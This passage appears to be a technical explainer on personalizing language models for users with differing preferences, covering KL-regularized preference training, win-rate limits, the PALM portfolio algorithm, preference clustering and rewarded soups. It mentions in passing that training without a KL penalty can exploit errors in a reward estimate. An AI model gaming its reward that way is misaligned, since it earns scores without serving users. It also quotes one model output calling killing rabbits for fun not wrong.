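# Serving users with different preferences: several fine-tuned models, or several samples from one model

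## Why one answer cannot suit every user

A large language model is a program that produces a text response to a text prompt. Late in training a model to be a chat assistant, developers use human judgements about which responses are better. These judgements conflict because people who type the same prompt often want different responses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Its explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

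A provider whose users have different preferences can keep several differently tuned models, create many models by averaging the parameters of a few, or run one model and let each user pick from several responses. Comparing these options requires a few technical tools, most of them standard.

### What preference training does to a model

Researchers call a language model a *policy*, meaning a rule, written π, that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. The model writes a response one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has just computed. Each complete response is a sample. Two samples for the same prompt may differ, and they differ more often when the policy spreads its probability more widely.

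To train on preferences, developers first need a number to maximise. In the usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out at book length, labellers compare pairs of responses and developers fit a *reward function* r(x, y) that scores the preferred responses higher. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers y to y′ is

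exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)].

Only the difference between two scores matters. Developers then fine-tune the model, meaning that they continue training an already capable base model, so as to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses the new policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the new policy often produces responses that the base model almost never would. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward function is only an estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well by exploiting the estimate's errors.

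This objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt, treat the probabilities π(y) as unknowns that must sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each of them to zero. That gives r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0, with the same constant λ for every response, and so

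π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities sum to one. Fine-tuning tilts the base model towards high-reward responses, and a smaller β tilts it harder. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a Bayesian update with the base model as the prior, and adds a caution: the algorithms in actual use optimise approximations to this objective, so real models only roughly follow the formula.

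### Two answers to a question about sleep

Lambert gives two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Answer A is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark, quiet room. Answer B is a structured plan, with steps for tonight, daily habits and a note on when to see a clinician. Suppose these are the only two acceptable responses, and that 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B (the shares are invented for illustration). A provider that gives every user the same answer will then give at least 40% of them the one they like less (40% if it always returns A, 60% if it always returns B).

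Ordinary preference training tends to make the policy more lopsided than the population. If labellers split 60/40, as users do, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the reward of A above that of B by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the base model produces A and B equally often, the fine-tuned policy returns A 60% of the time with β = 1, about 69% with β = 0.5, and about 98% with β = 0.1. The reward gap would be the same if every user chose A six times out of ten, so once developers pool the comparisons into one score, they cannot tell whether users have settled but opposing preferences or are each undecided.

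Lambert attributes the wordiness of preference-trained models partly to the same averaging. In his account, many people favour longer answers when they compare responses, and developers train towards the average labeller, so users who like brevity get long answers anyway.

Choosing between responses at random can satisfy fewer users than always returning the most popular one. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that returns A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches the population exactly, a goal that Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call distributional pluralism. But the choice does not depend on who is asking, so the chance that a random user receives their preferred answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% from always returning A. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that matching a population's frequencies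 does not guarantee a suitable response for any particular person.

For many prompts, a compromise such as the short answer with the plan underneath would probably please everybody. Users can also say what they want, and adding "in one sentence, please" to a prompt changes which response is best. The conflict remains when no compromise pleases everybody and users leave their preferences unstated. Lambert describes individual preferences as often inexpressible. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question, and that one person may want different answers on different days.

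### Two ways to write down disagreement

Papers use two quite different sets of terms to describe users who disagree, and much of the argument between fine-tuning several models and sampling several answers from one model depends on which set a paper uses.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, assume that everyone shares the same few reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and that people differ only in how much they care about each. A user is then a list of *preference weights*, non-negative numbers w₁, …, w_d that sum to one. The value of a policy π to that user is

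J(w, π) = w₁·E[r₁] + … + w_d·E[r_d] − f(π),

where E[rᵢ] is the average of reward i over prompts and over the policy's responses, and f(π) is a penalty for leaving the base model, commonly the KL term above.

For the sleep question, suppose a brevity reward gives 1 to A and 0 to B, and a thoroughness reward does the reverse. A user with weight w on brevity gets w from A and 1 − w from B, so the 60% who prefer A are those with w above one half. The weights also measure how strongly each user prefers one answer. With β = 0.5 and a base model that returns A and B equally often, the best policy for a user with w = 0.9 returns A about 83% of the time, compared with about 55% for a user with w = 0.55. Because w varies continuously, each value has in principle a different best policy, which gives what Kim and colleagues call "a potentially infinite family of policies".

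*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) does not assume that users share rewards. In its simplest version, each user has a *ranking* of all possible responses to each prompt, and the population is a distribution over rankings. The paper also allows noisy utilities, where each response on offer receives a partly random score and the user picks the highest. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger sets, is an example. Rankings and noisy utilities can give different results when a response appears twice. Suppose a user is offered two copies of A and one of B, with no systematic preference between A and B. If each copy of A gets its own random score, A wins two times in three. Under a ranking, the user's opinion of A is fixed, so the second copy adds nothing and A wins half the time.

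Rankings can express some preferences that weights cannot. Suppose there is also a medium-length answer C that scores 0.4 on both brevity and thoroughness. Its weighted score is 0.4 for every user, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, so no weights put C first, though some real users surely would. However, weights can carry over from one prompt to the next. A provider that learns someone's weight on brevity from the sleep question can apply it to a question about tax, whereas a ranking of sleep answers doesn't help with the tax question. Whether people's preferences are consistent enough across prompts for this to work is an empirical question, and the observation by Xie and colleagues about changing contexts gives some reason to doubt it.

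The two vocabularies also lead to different guarantees, and neither can be converted into the other. Kim and colleagues bound how far a user's J falls short of its best possible value, while Cai and Zheng bound how often users prefer what they receive to what a competitor would have given them.

### Win rates, and why one response stops at one half

Cai and Zheng measure a system by its *win rate*. The system offers one or more responses to a randomly drawn user, and a rival offers one. The win rate is the probability that the user likes at least one of the system's responses at least as much as the rival's. If the user has a fixed ranking and both offer the same response, that counts as a win for the system. The provider wants a win rate that is guaranteed against every possible rival, including one that knows the system's policy and picks its response to beat it.

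With one response per prompt, no method can guarantee a win rate above 50% across all populations. This is easiest to see when a coin flip settles ties. A rival that runs an exact copy of the system's policy then wins half the time by symmetry.

Counting ties as wins for the system raises its win rate only a little, and by less as the number of possible responses grows. Suppose there are m possible responses and users' rankings are spread evenly over every possible order. The rival picks the response the system produces least often, so they tie with probability at most 1/m. Otherwise the system wins half the time, so its win rate is at most ½(1 + 1/m). That is 55% with ten possible responses and 50.5% with a hundred. Cai and Zheng prove this bound for rankings, and a limit of one half for Plackett–Luce preferences.

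These are worst cases over populations, and some populations allow a higher guaranteed win rate. In the sleep example, always returning A guarantees 60%, because the strongest rival returns B and loses to A with 60% of users. Mixing A and B in the ratio 60 to 40 guarantees 76% if ties go to the system. But as computed above, the mixture gives fewer users their favourite answer than always returning A does. A win rate compares a system with its competitors, so a provider who cares how many users are content should measure that separately.

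One half is achievable, at least in theory. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that treats alignment as a game between two policies and looks for its equilibrium, guarantees at least that much for every population in Cai and Zheng's framework, though it sometimes has to randomise between answers. For example, if three equal groups of users rank three answers P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, then two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. Whichever fixed answer a system gives, two thirds of users prefer the same alternative. A single reward score cannot represent this cycle, because it always puts the answers in one order.

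### A model for each user, and the alternatives

Ideally, each user would have their own model. Xie and colleagues formalise this by making the reward depend on the user, r(x, y, u), and seeking a policy for each user u that maximises that user's average reward. In the sleep example, 60% of users would have a model that returns A and 40% would have one that returns B, so everyone would get the answer they prefer.

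Hardly anyone thinks a provider could afford to tune a separate model for each user. Cai and Zheng call it "prohibitively expensive" in computation and human effort. Kim and colleagues list the overheads of training, storing, serving and operating many separately tuned models. A service of ChatGPT's size in 2025 would have needed 500 million of them. Even if computing were cheaper, data would be an obstacle, because one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn from, as Xie and colleagues point out. They suggest pooling users with similar tastes, which gives up some personalization.

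A provider can keep a *family of models*, several versions of one base model, each fine-tuned for a different preference. For the sleep question, two versions would be enough, one terse and one thorough, as long as the provider had a way to send each user to the right one. The versions can be complete models or *adapters*, which are small sets of extra parameters that specialise a shared base. Kim and colleagues work on a *portfolio*, a small family chosen to include a near-optimal model for every possible set of preference weights.

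Another option is to train only a few models and make the rest by averaging them. The provider fine-tunes one copy of the base model for brevity and another for thoroughness, then takes a weighted average of their parameters. The averaged model is called a *rewarded soup*. A user who puts 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on thoroughness gets a model mixed in those proportions. The provider can make a model for any proportions this way without further training.

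The remaining option is *inference-time selection*, in which the provider draws several samples from one model for the same prompt and the user keeps the preferred one. If the samples include both A and B, users in either camp can take their favourite. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitably trained policy can guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1) with k samples, so the one-half limit is the case k = 1. Some products already show users more than one response. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two completions, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request. Where reading several answers is too much trouble, a *selector*, a program that predicts the user's preference, can choose for the user.

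## The case for keeping several separately tuned models

Developers can optimise a separate model for each trade-off that users want. When they fine-tune a model for people who care mostly about brevity, they reward brief answers on every kind of prompt in the training data, so the model tends to be brief whether the question is about tax or sleep. The user chooses a model once and then reads one answer per prompt. The provider knows which models it is offering and can test each one before release. Kim and colleagues point out that this testing, by human review or by deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, is expensive, which is a reason to keep the number of models small.

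The straightforward way to build a family of models comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of training systems on several rewards at once. Developers pick a set of preference weights, fine-tune one model for each by maximising J, and give each user the model that scores best under that user's weights. The difficulty is that the number of models grows quickly with the number of rewards. If weights move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible combinations for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. For 19 rewards, the number in one of the experiments below, there are about 13 million, and each would need its own training run.

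### How few models are enough

Most of those models would be nearly interchangeable. In the sleep question, the rewards are for brevity and thoroughness, the KL penalty has strength β = 0.5, and the base model returns the short answer A and the long answer B equally often. If the provider keeps only the base model, a user who cares only about brevity gets a value of 0.5, which is 30% less than the 0.72 from that user's best policy. With two models, tuned for brevity weights of 0.3 and 0.7, no user falls more than 9% short of their best value. With three, tuned for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, no user falls more than 4% short. Without the penalty, two models would be enough to give every user their best value, because each user's best policy would be to always return A or always return B.

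Kim and colleagues make this precise. Write opt(w) for the value of the best policy for weights w. A policy π is an (ε, δ)-approximation for w if

J(w, π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt(w) − δ.

An (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio is a set of policies that contains such an approximation for every w. The three sleep models form a (0.04, 0)-approximate portfolio. Because J averages over prompts, a model can meet this standard and still serve a user badly on a particular prompt.

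The idea behind the method is that a model tuned for nearby weights is near-optimal. Suppose two weight vectors w and v differ in each coordinate i by at most ε′vᵢ + δ′. Let R_max be the largest total of average rewards (in absolute value) that any policy earns, and f_max the largest penalty that any policy incurs. Then switching from one set of weights to the other changes the value of any policy by at most

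ξ = ε′(opt(v) + f_max) + δ′R_max.

Write π_w and π_v for the best policies for w and v. Judged by v, π_w is worth at most ξ less than when judged by w. Judged by w, it is at least as good as π_v, which in turn is worth at most ξ less there than it is under v. Putting these together,

J(v, π_w) ≥ J(w, π_w) − ξ ≥ J(w, π_v) − ξ ≥ opt(v) − 2ξ.

So π_w is a (2ε′, 2(δ′R_max + ε′f_max))-approximation for v. The proof assumes that every average reward is non-negative, but in one of the experiments some may be negative.

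### How PALM chooses which models to train

Kim and colleagues turn this lemma into an algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs). PALM lays a grid over the possible weights, trains models until they cover every grid point, and then discards the redundant ones.

Evenly spaced weights make a poor grid. With steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point to the weights (0.95, 0.05) can be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on the second reward. Spacing the points by percentages instead fixes that but needs endless points near zero: to come within 10% of (0.99, 0.01), a grid point must have a second weight within 0.001 of the target. PALM uses a hybrid. It starts from the list of values

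0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)², …, 1,

forms every vector that has a 1 in at least one place and values from the list elsewhere, and divides each vector by its sum. The values rise by a constant percentage, except that PALM ignores differences below α. With μ = 0.4 and α = 0.2 the list has seven values and the grid for two rewards has 13 points.

Training a model for every grid point would already give a valid portfolio. The second step, lazy search, avoids most of that work. After training a model, developers measure its average rewards and its penalty once, and its value for any other weights is then simple arithmetic. PALM can therefore look up the best value R that any existing model achieves at a grid point v. It can't look up opt(v) without training a model there, but it can compute upper bounds on it:

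- Because rewards are limited in size, opt(v) ≤ opt(w) + R_max · maxᵢ|wᵢ − vᵢ| for any w where a model already exists.
- For a fixed policy, J is linear in the weights. The best value opt is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex. If v lies between weight vectors that already have models, opt(v) is at most the corresponding average of their optimal values.
- If w and v are close in the sense of the lemma, with ε′ below one half, rearranging the lemma gives opt(v) ≤ [J(v, π_w) + 2(δ′R_max + ε′f_max)] / (1 − 2ε′).

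PALM takes the lowest of the three as U. If R is at least (1 − μ)U − α, where μ and α are tolerances set for this step, the existing models cover v and no training is necessary. Otherwise, PALM trains a model at the grid point that misses this condition by the most and checks the whole grid again.

In the sleep example, suppose the provider has models for brevity weights of 0.5 and 1, with optimal values of 0.5 and 0.717. By convexity, the optimal value for a weight of 0.75 is at most their average, 0.608. The better of the two existing models has a value of 0.526 for that user, so it falls short of the optimum by at most 13.5%. A provider with a tolerance of 15% can skip training a model for that weight. The true optimum is 0.560, so the true shortfall is only 6%. Because the check can overestimate the shortfall, it may lead a provider to train more models than it needs.

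The search can still leave redundant models, because later ones may serve all the users an earlier one was trained for. The last step therefore prunes the models, without further training. It lists which grid points each model covers and looks for a small set of models that covers them all. This is the set cover problem, and PALM uses the standard greedy method, which repeatedly picks the model that covers the most remaining points.

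### What the theorem promises

Given a target μ and α, and fine-tuning that really finds the best policy for each w, Kim and colleagues prove that PALM returns an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio with ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3dαR_max + 2μf_max. For d rewards, the portfolio contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

models. Take μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The bracket comes to about 278, so the bound is about 560 models for two rewards and about 230,000 for three. With that many models, the theorem promises each user 80% of the best achievable value, less the additive term δ.

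Part of this comes from generous rounding in the proof. The grid for these settings has 285 points with two rewards and about 61,000 with three. These are still too many to train separately, and each further reward multiplies the number by a hundred or more. The growth is slower if each user cares about only a few rewards. PALM can then build a separate grid for each small subset of rewards, and for a fixed subset size the bound grows polynomially with d. For instance, 19 rewards form 171 pairs, and each pair needs only a two-reward grid.

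### The portfolios Kim and colleagues built

Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks and compared it with two simpler ways of picking weights, even spacing and random sampling. They measured each portfolio by its worst shortfall. For each of a set of held-out weight vectors, they obtained a policy specifically for those weights and computed the percentage by which the portfolio's best member fell below it. The worst shortfall is the largest of these percentages. The table gives the results for the largest portfolio for each task, which has between three and six members.

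| Task and rewards | How they obtained each policy | Grid points | Policies obtained in search | Final portfolio | Worst shortfall: PALM | Even spacing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM: brevity, helpfulness | full fine-tuning | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety Alignment: helpfulness, harmlessness | mixing at decoding time | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Helpful Assistants: helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | mixing at decoding time | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 26% |
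| HelpSteer: four quality scores | LoRA adapters | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

Only the RLVR-GSM and HelpSteer portfolios consist of separately trained models. In the other two tasks, each portfolio member is a setting of a method that blends the word probabilities of a few single-reward models as they generate text. Both trained portfolios start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about three billion parameters. On RLVR-GSM, a set of mathematics problems, an answer earns the brevity reward only if it is correct, so a model can't score well by giving short wrong answers.

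PALM's most impressive result is on HelpSteer, where it covered a grid of 14,911 points with 11 or 12 training runs and kept five of the resulting models. It saved far fewer runs on RLVR-GSM, which has 13 grid points. There, the search that produced the largest portfolio allowed no tolerance and needed 6 to 13 runs, depending on random variation in training.

The theorem gives these results little support. The HelpSteer grid uses coarse settings, μ = 0.2 and α = 0.09. With these values, the proof guarantees each user at most 60% of opt(w), minus an allowance of at least 0.72R_max. Since opt(w) can't exceed R_max, the guaranteed value is below zero. The proof also assumes that scores aren't negative, but the rescaled HelpSteer scores can be, and the experiments did not enforce all the theorem's conditions on the tolerances. The finding that five models are enough for HelpSteer is therefore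 empirical, and it comes from one base model and four scores.

The percentages also mean different things on different tasks, because they depend on where the scale's zero lies. For HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues rescaled each score so that the base model averages about zero, so a 6.8% shortfall means losing 6.8% of the improvement that separate tuning would have brought. The average shortfall across test weights was only 1.1%. For RLVR-GSM, they set the zero of the helpfulness scale at the lowest score in a calibration set, which makes small percentage shortfalls easier to get. A single well-chosen model came within 7.8% of the best for every test user, and using three models instead of one gained those users at most a few percentage points.

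The comparison with simpler methods somewhat favors PALM. For a portfolio of five, the simpler methods got exactly five training runs, while PALM got 11 or 12 and kept the best five models. To address this, Kim and colleagues tested a variant that uses an evenly spaced grid but keeps PALM's search and pruning, with a similar amount of training. On HelpSteer with five models, the variant's worst shortfall was 9.8%, compared with 14.6% for plain even spacing and 6.8% for PALM. By that measure, more than half of PALM's advantage comes from training extra models and choosing among them, and the rest comes from its hybrid grid.

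The results of even spacing also depended partly on luck on tasks with three or more rewards. To get five evenly spaced weight vectors for three rewards, Kim and colleagues drew five at random from a grid of six, which can leave out a vector that puts all the weight on one reward. On Helpful Assistants, the worst shortfall of the evenly spaced portfolio rose from 4.5% with four members to 13.7% with five, then fell to 1.0% with six. But PALM still beat even spacing on the trained models when they repeated the training with different random seeds. The worst shortfall of its five-model HelpSteer portfolios ranged from 5.5% to 8.0%, compared with 14.4% to 14.9% for even spacing.

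### Nineteen rewards, and a question about rabbits

The reward model behind HelpSteer produces 19 scores. Kim and colleagues tuned their models on only four of them (coherence, safety, code readability and a score labelled Prometheus), chosen because they overlap little. They tested the same portfolios on users with weights over all 19. The worst shortfall rose from 17.6% to 20.6% with two models and from 14.2% to 16.7% with three. If that holds generally, a provider can cover a long list of rewards by training on a few, because many rewards are correlated.

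However, the test was fairly lenient. Half of its 100 weight vectors put all their weight on the original four scores. Another 40 were drawn from a uniform distribution over all 19, where the largest single weight averages only about 19%, so most of these simulated users care a little about everything. A user who cares almost entirely about one of the 15 omitted scores is a harder case, and few of the test vectors come close to it. Kim and colleagues had removed verbosity and complexity from the pool before choosing the four, so verbosity was among the omitted scores. A provider whose users disagree mainly about length would have to put verbosity back in the pool.

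An example from the Safety Alignment task shows how even spacing can waste a model. The prompt was "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" With all the weight on the first reward, the answer was that it depends on your perspective. With all the weight on the second, the answer began "No, it is not wrong to kill rabbits for fun". An evenly spaced portfolio of three adds the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which produced almost the same answer as the second, with a few stray fragments of text. PALM instead added (0.70, 0.30), which produced the answer that people generally consider it wrong.

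This is one prompt, and the example uses decoding settings rather than trained models, but the answers cast doubt on choosing weights by name. If the weights follow the order in which Kim and colleagues list the rewards, the second is for harmlessness, and full weight on it gave the most permissive answer. Neither extreme said that killing rabbits for fun is wrong, though a mixture of the two did. A user who picks the "harmless" model by its label might not get the behavior they expect, which is an argument for letting people see what each model does before they choose.

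### What the weights leave out

The guarantee covers every user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the chosen rewards. It does not cover a user whose favourite is C, the medium-length sleep answer, because no set of weights ranks C first. J depends only on averages, so if we ignore the penalty, a model that returns A half the time and B half the time scores higher under every set of weights than one that always returns C. A user who wants a moderate answer every time would still prefer the model that always returns C.

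Another limit is that no training method is sure to find the best policy. Kim and colleagues call the fine-tuning step a policy oracle, a procedure that takes weights and returns a policy. They show that if the oracle is only an (ε̂, δ̂)-approximation, its errors add to those of the portfolio. In their experiments, though, they compare the portfolio with what the same fine-tuning procedure achieves when run for the test weights. A small shortfall therefore means that five models do about as well as many models trained the same way. It does not show whether that training was good or, since reward models did all the scoring, whether people would be satisfied with the model the portfolio gives them.

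Developers must also choose the rewards before training starts. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, object that cultural, political and geographical factors shape preferences in ways that are hard to anticipate. Asking labellers to rate every response on several dimensions also costs more than asking which of two they prefer. The difficulty of anticipating preferences is a problem for PALM, which can spread models well over the rewards it is given but cannot detect a missing one.

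### Finding the groups in the data

A provider can look for groups of users who make similar choices and tune a model for each group, instead of choosing rewards. Nobody needs to label the groups in advance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens this approach to moving from an election with one winner to one with several.

Because one person rarely provides enough data, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) pool data across users in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They assume that a shared network turns each response into a short list of features, and that each user has a personal set of weights for how much each feature matters. Everyone's data can then help train the network. When there is too little data to estimate even the personal weights, they sort users into clusters and learn one reward function per cluster, which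 developers can use to tune a model for that cluster. Larger clusters provide more data for each reward function but hide more disagreement among their members.

Chidambaram and colleagues skip the reward function. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly so that it makes the responses people chose more likely relative to the ones they rejected. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, starts with K copies of the base model, one for each supposed type of user, and repeats two steps:

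- For each labeller, compute the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's current share of the population, multiplied by the probabilities that the type's model assigns to each choice the labeller made.
- Update the shares, then retrain each model on everybody's comparisons, counting each labeller's data in proportion to the probability that the labeller belongs to that type.

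Suppose two types of user are equally common, and that terse users choose the shorter answer 80% of the time while thorough users choose it 20% of the time. Someone who chooses the shorter answer once has an 80% chance of being the terse type, which rises to 98% if they choose it three times out of three. Labellers whose type is uncertain contribute to both models, so the algorithm doesn't have to assign each of them to a single group.

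The example also shows why it matters to collect several choices from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one two-way comparison, no amount of data can reveal the distribution of preferences. As with the 60/40 split over the sleep answers, opposing preferences can look like indecision. If half the population strongly prefers brevity and the other half prefers thoroughness just as strongly, every pair of answers splits them evenly, and the provider cannot tell whether it needs two models or one.

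As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing users three responses and asking for their favourite. If users in the divided population give A, C and B rewards of 2, 0 and −2, or the reverse, only about 12% choose C, the answer of middling length, whereas an indifferent population would choose it a third of the time. If the reward is linear in known features, and there are enough users and enough variety in the responses, one such choice per user is sufficient to recover the whole distribution of preferences. They report that three-way choices also worked better in their experiments. Recording who made each comparison helps too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes linking two comparisons by the same labeller as the minimum information needed even to train one policy for a mixed population.

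Somebody still has to decide how many groups there are. EM-DPO treats this number, K, as a setting to tune. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) doesn't fix the number but connects users according to a similarity threshold, which somebody must also choose. Some evidence suggests that a single group is too few. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses clusters to make different users' rewards comparable during training, one cluster gave worse results than a finer division. But that experiment did not compare sets of separately tuned models, so it doesn't show how many a provider should keep.

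A provider can add groups without collecting new data for each model. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a version for robots that rescores one shared pool of recorded behaviour with each group's learned reward, then trains a policy for each group on the rescored data. The provider must still match each new user to a group. For users it can't place, Chidambaram and colleagues train one more policy on the combined data. They define a group's regret as the reward it loses by using this policy instead of its own model, and try to minimise the largest regret of any group.

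People may also fall between groups. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a blend of K prototypes, with non-negative proportions that sum to one, and learns the prototypes and proportions from comparisons. A new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate their proportions. PAL learns reward functions and does not tune a language model for each prototype, but its proportions have the same form as the preference weights in PALM. In one version of PAL, a user's reward is the weighted sum of the prototypes' rewards. A provider could therefore use PAL to learn rewards from data and PALM to decide which models to train on them. This would relax the requirement to name the rewards in advance, though the provider would still be assuming that weighted sums describe its users' preferences.

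## Rewarded soups: making many models out of a few by averaging weights

A provider that uses PALM has to decide which trade-offs to train models for. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) postpones that decision until after training, by averaging the parameters of models trained on one reward each. Researchers also call parameters weights, so "weight averaging" in this literature means averaging parameters, not a user's preference weights.

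### From a few trained models to any mixture

The provider starts with a model that already follows instructions and makes one copy for each of N rewards. It fine-tunes each copy separately on its own reward, using the same algorithm and settings for all of them. This produces N lists of parameters, θ₁, …, θ_N. Rame and colleagues fine-tune with reinforcement learning, but *OrthAlign* (2025) describes a variant that trains each copy with DPO on its own set of comparisons.

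To serve a user, the provider picks coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N, which are non-negative and sum to one, and computes

θ_λ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N.

This is ordinary averaging, done separately for each parameter. If a parameter is 0.2 in the brevity model and 0.6 in the thoroughness model, a 70/30 mixture sets it to 0.32. The averaged model is the same size as the originals and takes no longer to answer a prompt.

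The provider can pick λ in two ways. If users state their preference weights, it can use those as the coefficients. Otherwise, it can try many values of λ, generate answers to some held-out prompts with each averaged model, and keep the model whose answers score best by the user's standard. The second way takes more computing, but only to generate and score answers.

Two trained models give a continuous line of mixtures and three give a triangle, but the provider only has to store the trained models. For the 19 HelpSteer rewards, 19 training runs would replace the 13 million that a grid with steps of 0.1 requires. The provider can compute a new average when a user's preferences change, and can add a reward by training one more model without retraining the others. With many rewards, though, trying random values of λ samples the possible mixtures very sparsely, so the provider depends more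 on users to say how much weight they give each reward.

In the sleep example, averaging gives exactly the same policy as training a model directly for the user. Suppose a model has a single parameter t, the log odds that it returns the short answer A rather than the long answer B. The base model has t = 0. With β = 0.5, training for brevity alone gives t = 2, so the model returns A 88% of the time, and training for thoroughness alone gives t = −2. For a user with a weight of 0.7 on brevity, the weighted average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, so the averaged model returns A 69% of the time.

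The reason lies in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let πᵢ be the best policy for reward i alone. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log π_w(y | x) = w₁ · log π₁(y | x) + … + w_d · log π_d(y | x) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every response. The best policy for a mixture of rewards is therefore an average of the single-reward policies, as long as we average the logarithms of their probabilities. In the example the only parameter is a difference of log-probabilities, so averaging parameters does the same thing. In a real network, billions of parameters affect the log-probabilities in complicated ways, and nothing in the formula says that averaging them will work.

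### Why the models need a shared starting point

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to questions followed by a unit that responds to code, and a second network has the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks behave identically, but each unit in their average responds half to questions and half to code. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) describes the result as a loss barrier, a stretch of the straight line between two networks where the error is much higher than at either end.

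Networks that start from the same trained model mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly and leaves the units in place. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained parameters ended up close together, made similar mistakes and had no barrier between them, while classifiers trained from random parameters ended up far apart, in separate low-error regions. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* when the error stays nearly constant along the straight line between them. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that in such pairs the internal signals are linearly connected too, in nearly every layer.

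When two models are close together, averaging their parameters is also nearly the same as averaging their outputs. Rame and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion, adapting earlier proofs. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output and θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Expanding around θ_λ,

f(x, θ₁) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) + λ · ∇f · (θ₁ − θ₂)

f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) − (1 − λ) · ∇f · (θ₁ − θ₂).

Adding 1 − λ times the first line to λ times the second cancels the gradient terms and leaves f(x, θ_λ) plus an error roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the models. A language model's outputs are scores that determine the log-probability of each next word, so when the models are close, averaging their parameters approximates the averaging of log-probabilities that the formula above calls for. The match is still not exact, because the formula applies to whole responses, while the model rescales its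 probabilities after every word.

Parameter averaging is much older than language models. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 on averaging the successive states of a single training run, and *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) applied a version of this to neural networks. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged models from separate runs. They fine-tuned 72 copies of an image model for the same task with different training settings, then averaged a subset, adding a model only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The averaged model classified 81.0% of test images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the best single model. Averaging the predictions of all 72 models gave 81.2% but took 72 times as much computation per image.

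Later that year, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) combined models trained for different tasks. The team subtracted the pre-trained parameters θ₀ from each fine-tuned model's parameters θᵢ to get a task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, then added several of these vectors to θ₀. With two image tasks, the combined model kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and with all eight tasks the best combination kept 91.2%. A rewarded soup is a case of the same arithmetic, since the λᵢ sum to one and so θ_λ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Nτ_N. But Wortsman's and Ilharco's teams each wanted one model that was good at everything they tested, while a provider using rewarded soups varies the proportions from user to user. Researchers are still extending the approach, for example in *VC-Soup* (2026) and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026).

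### Two hypotheses and a lemma

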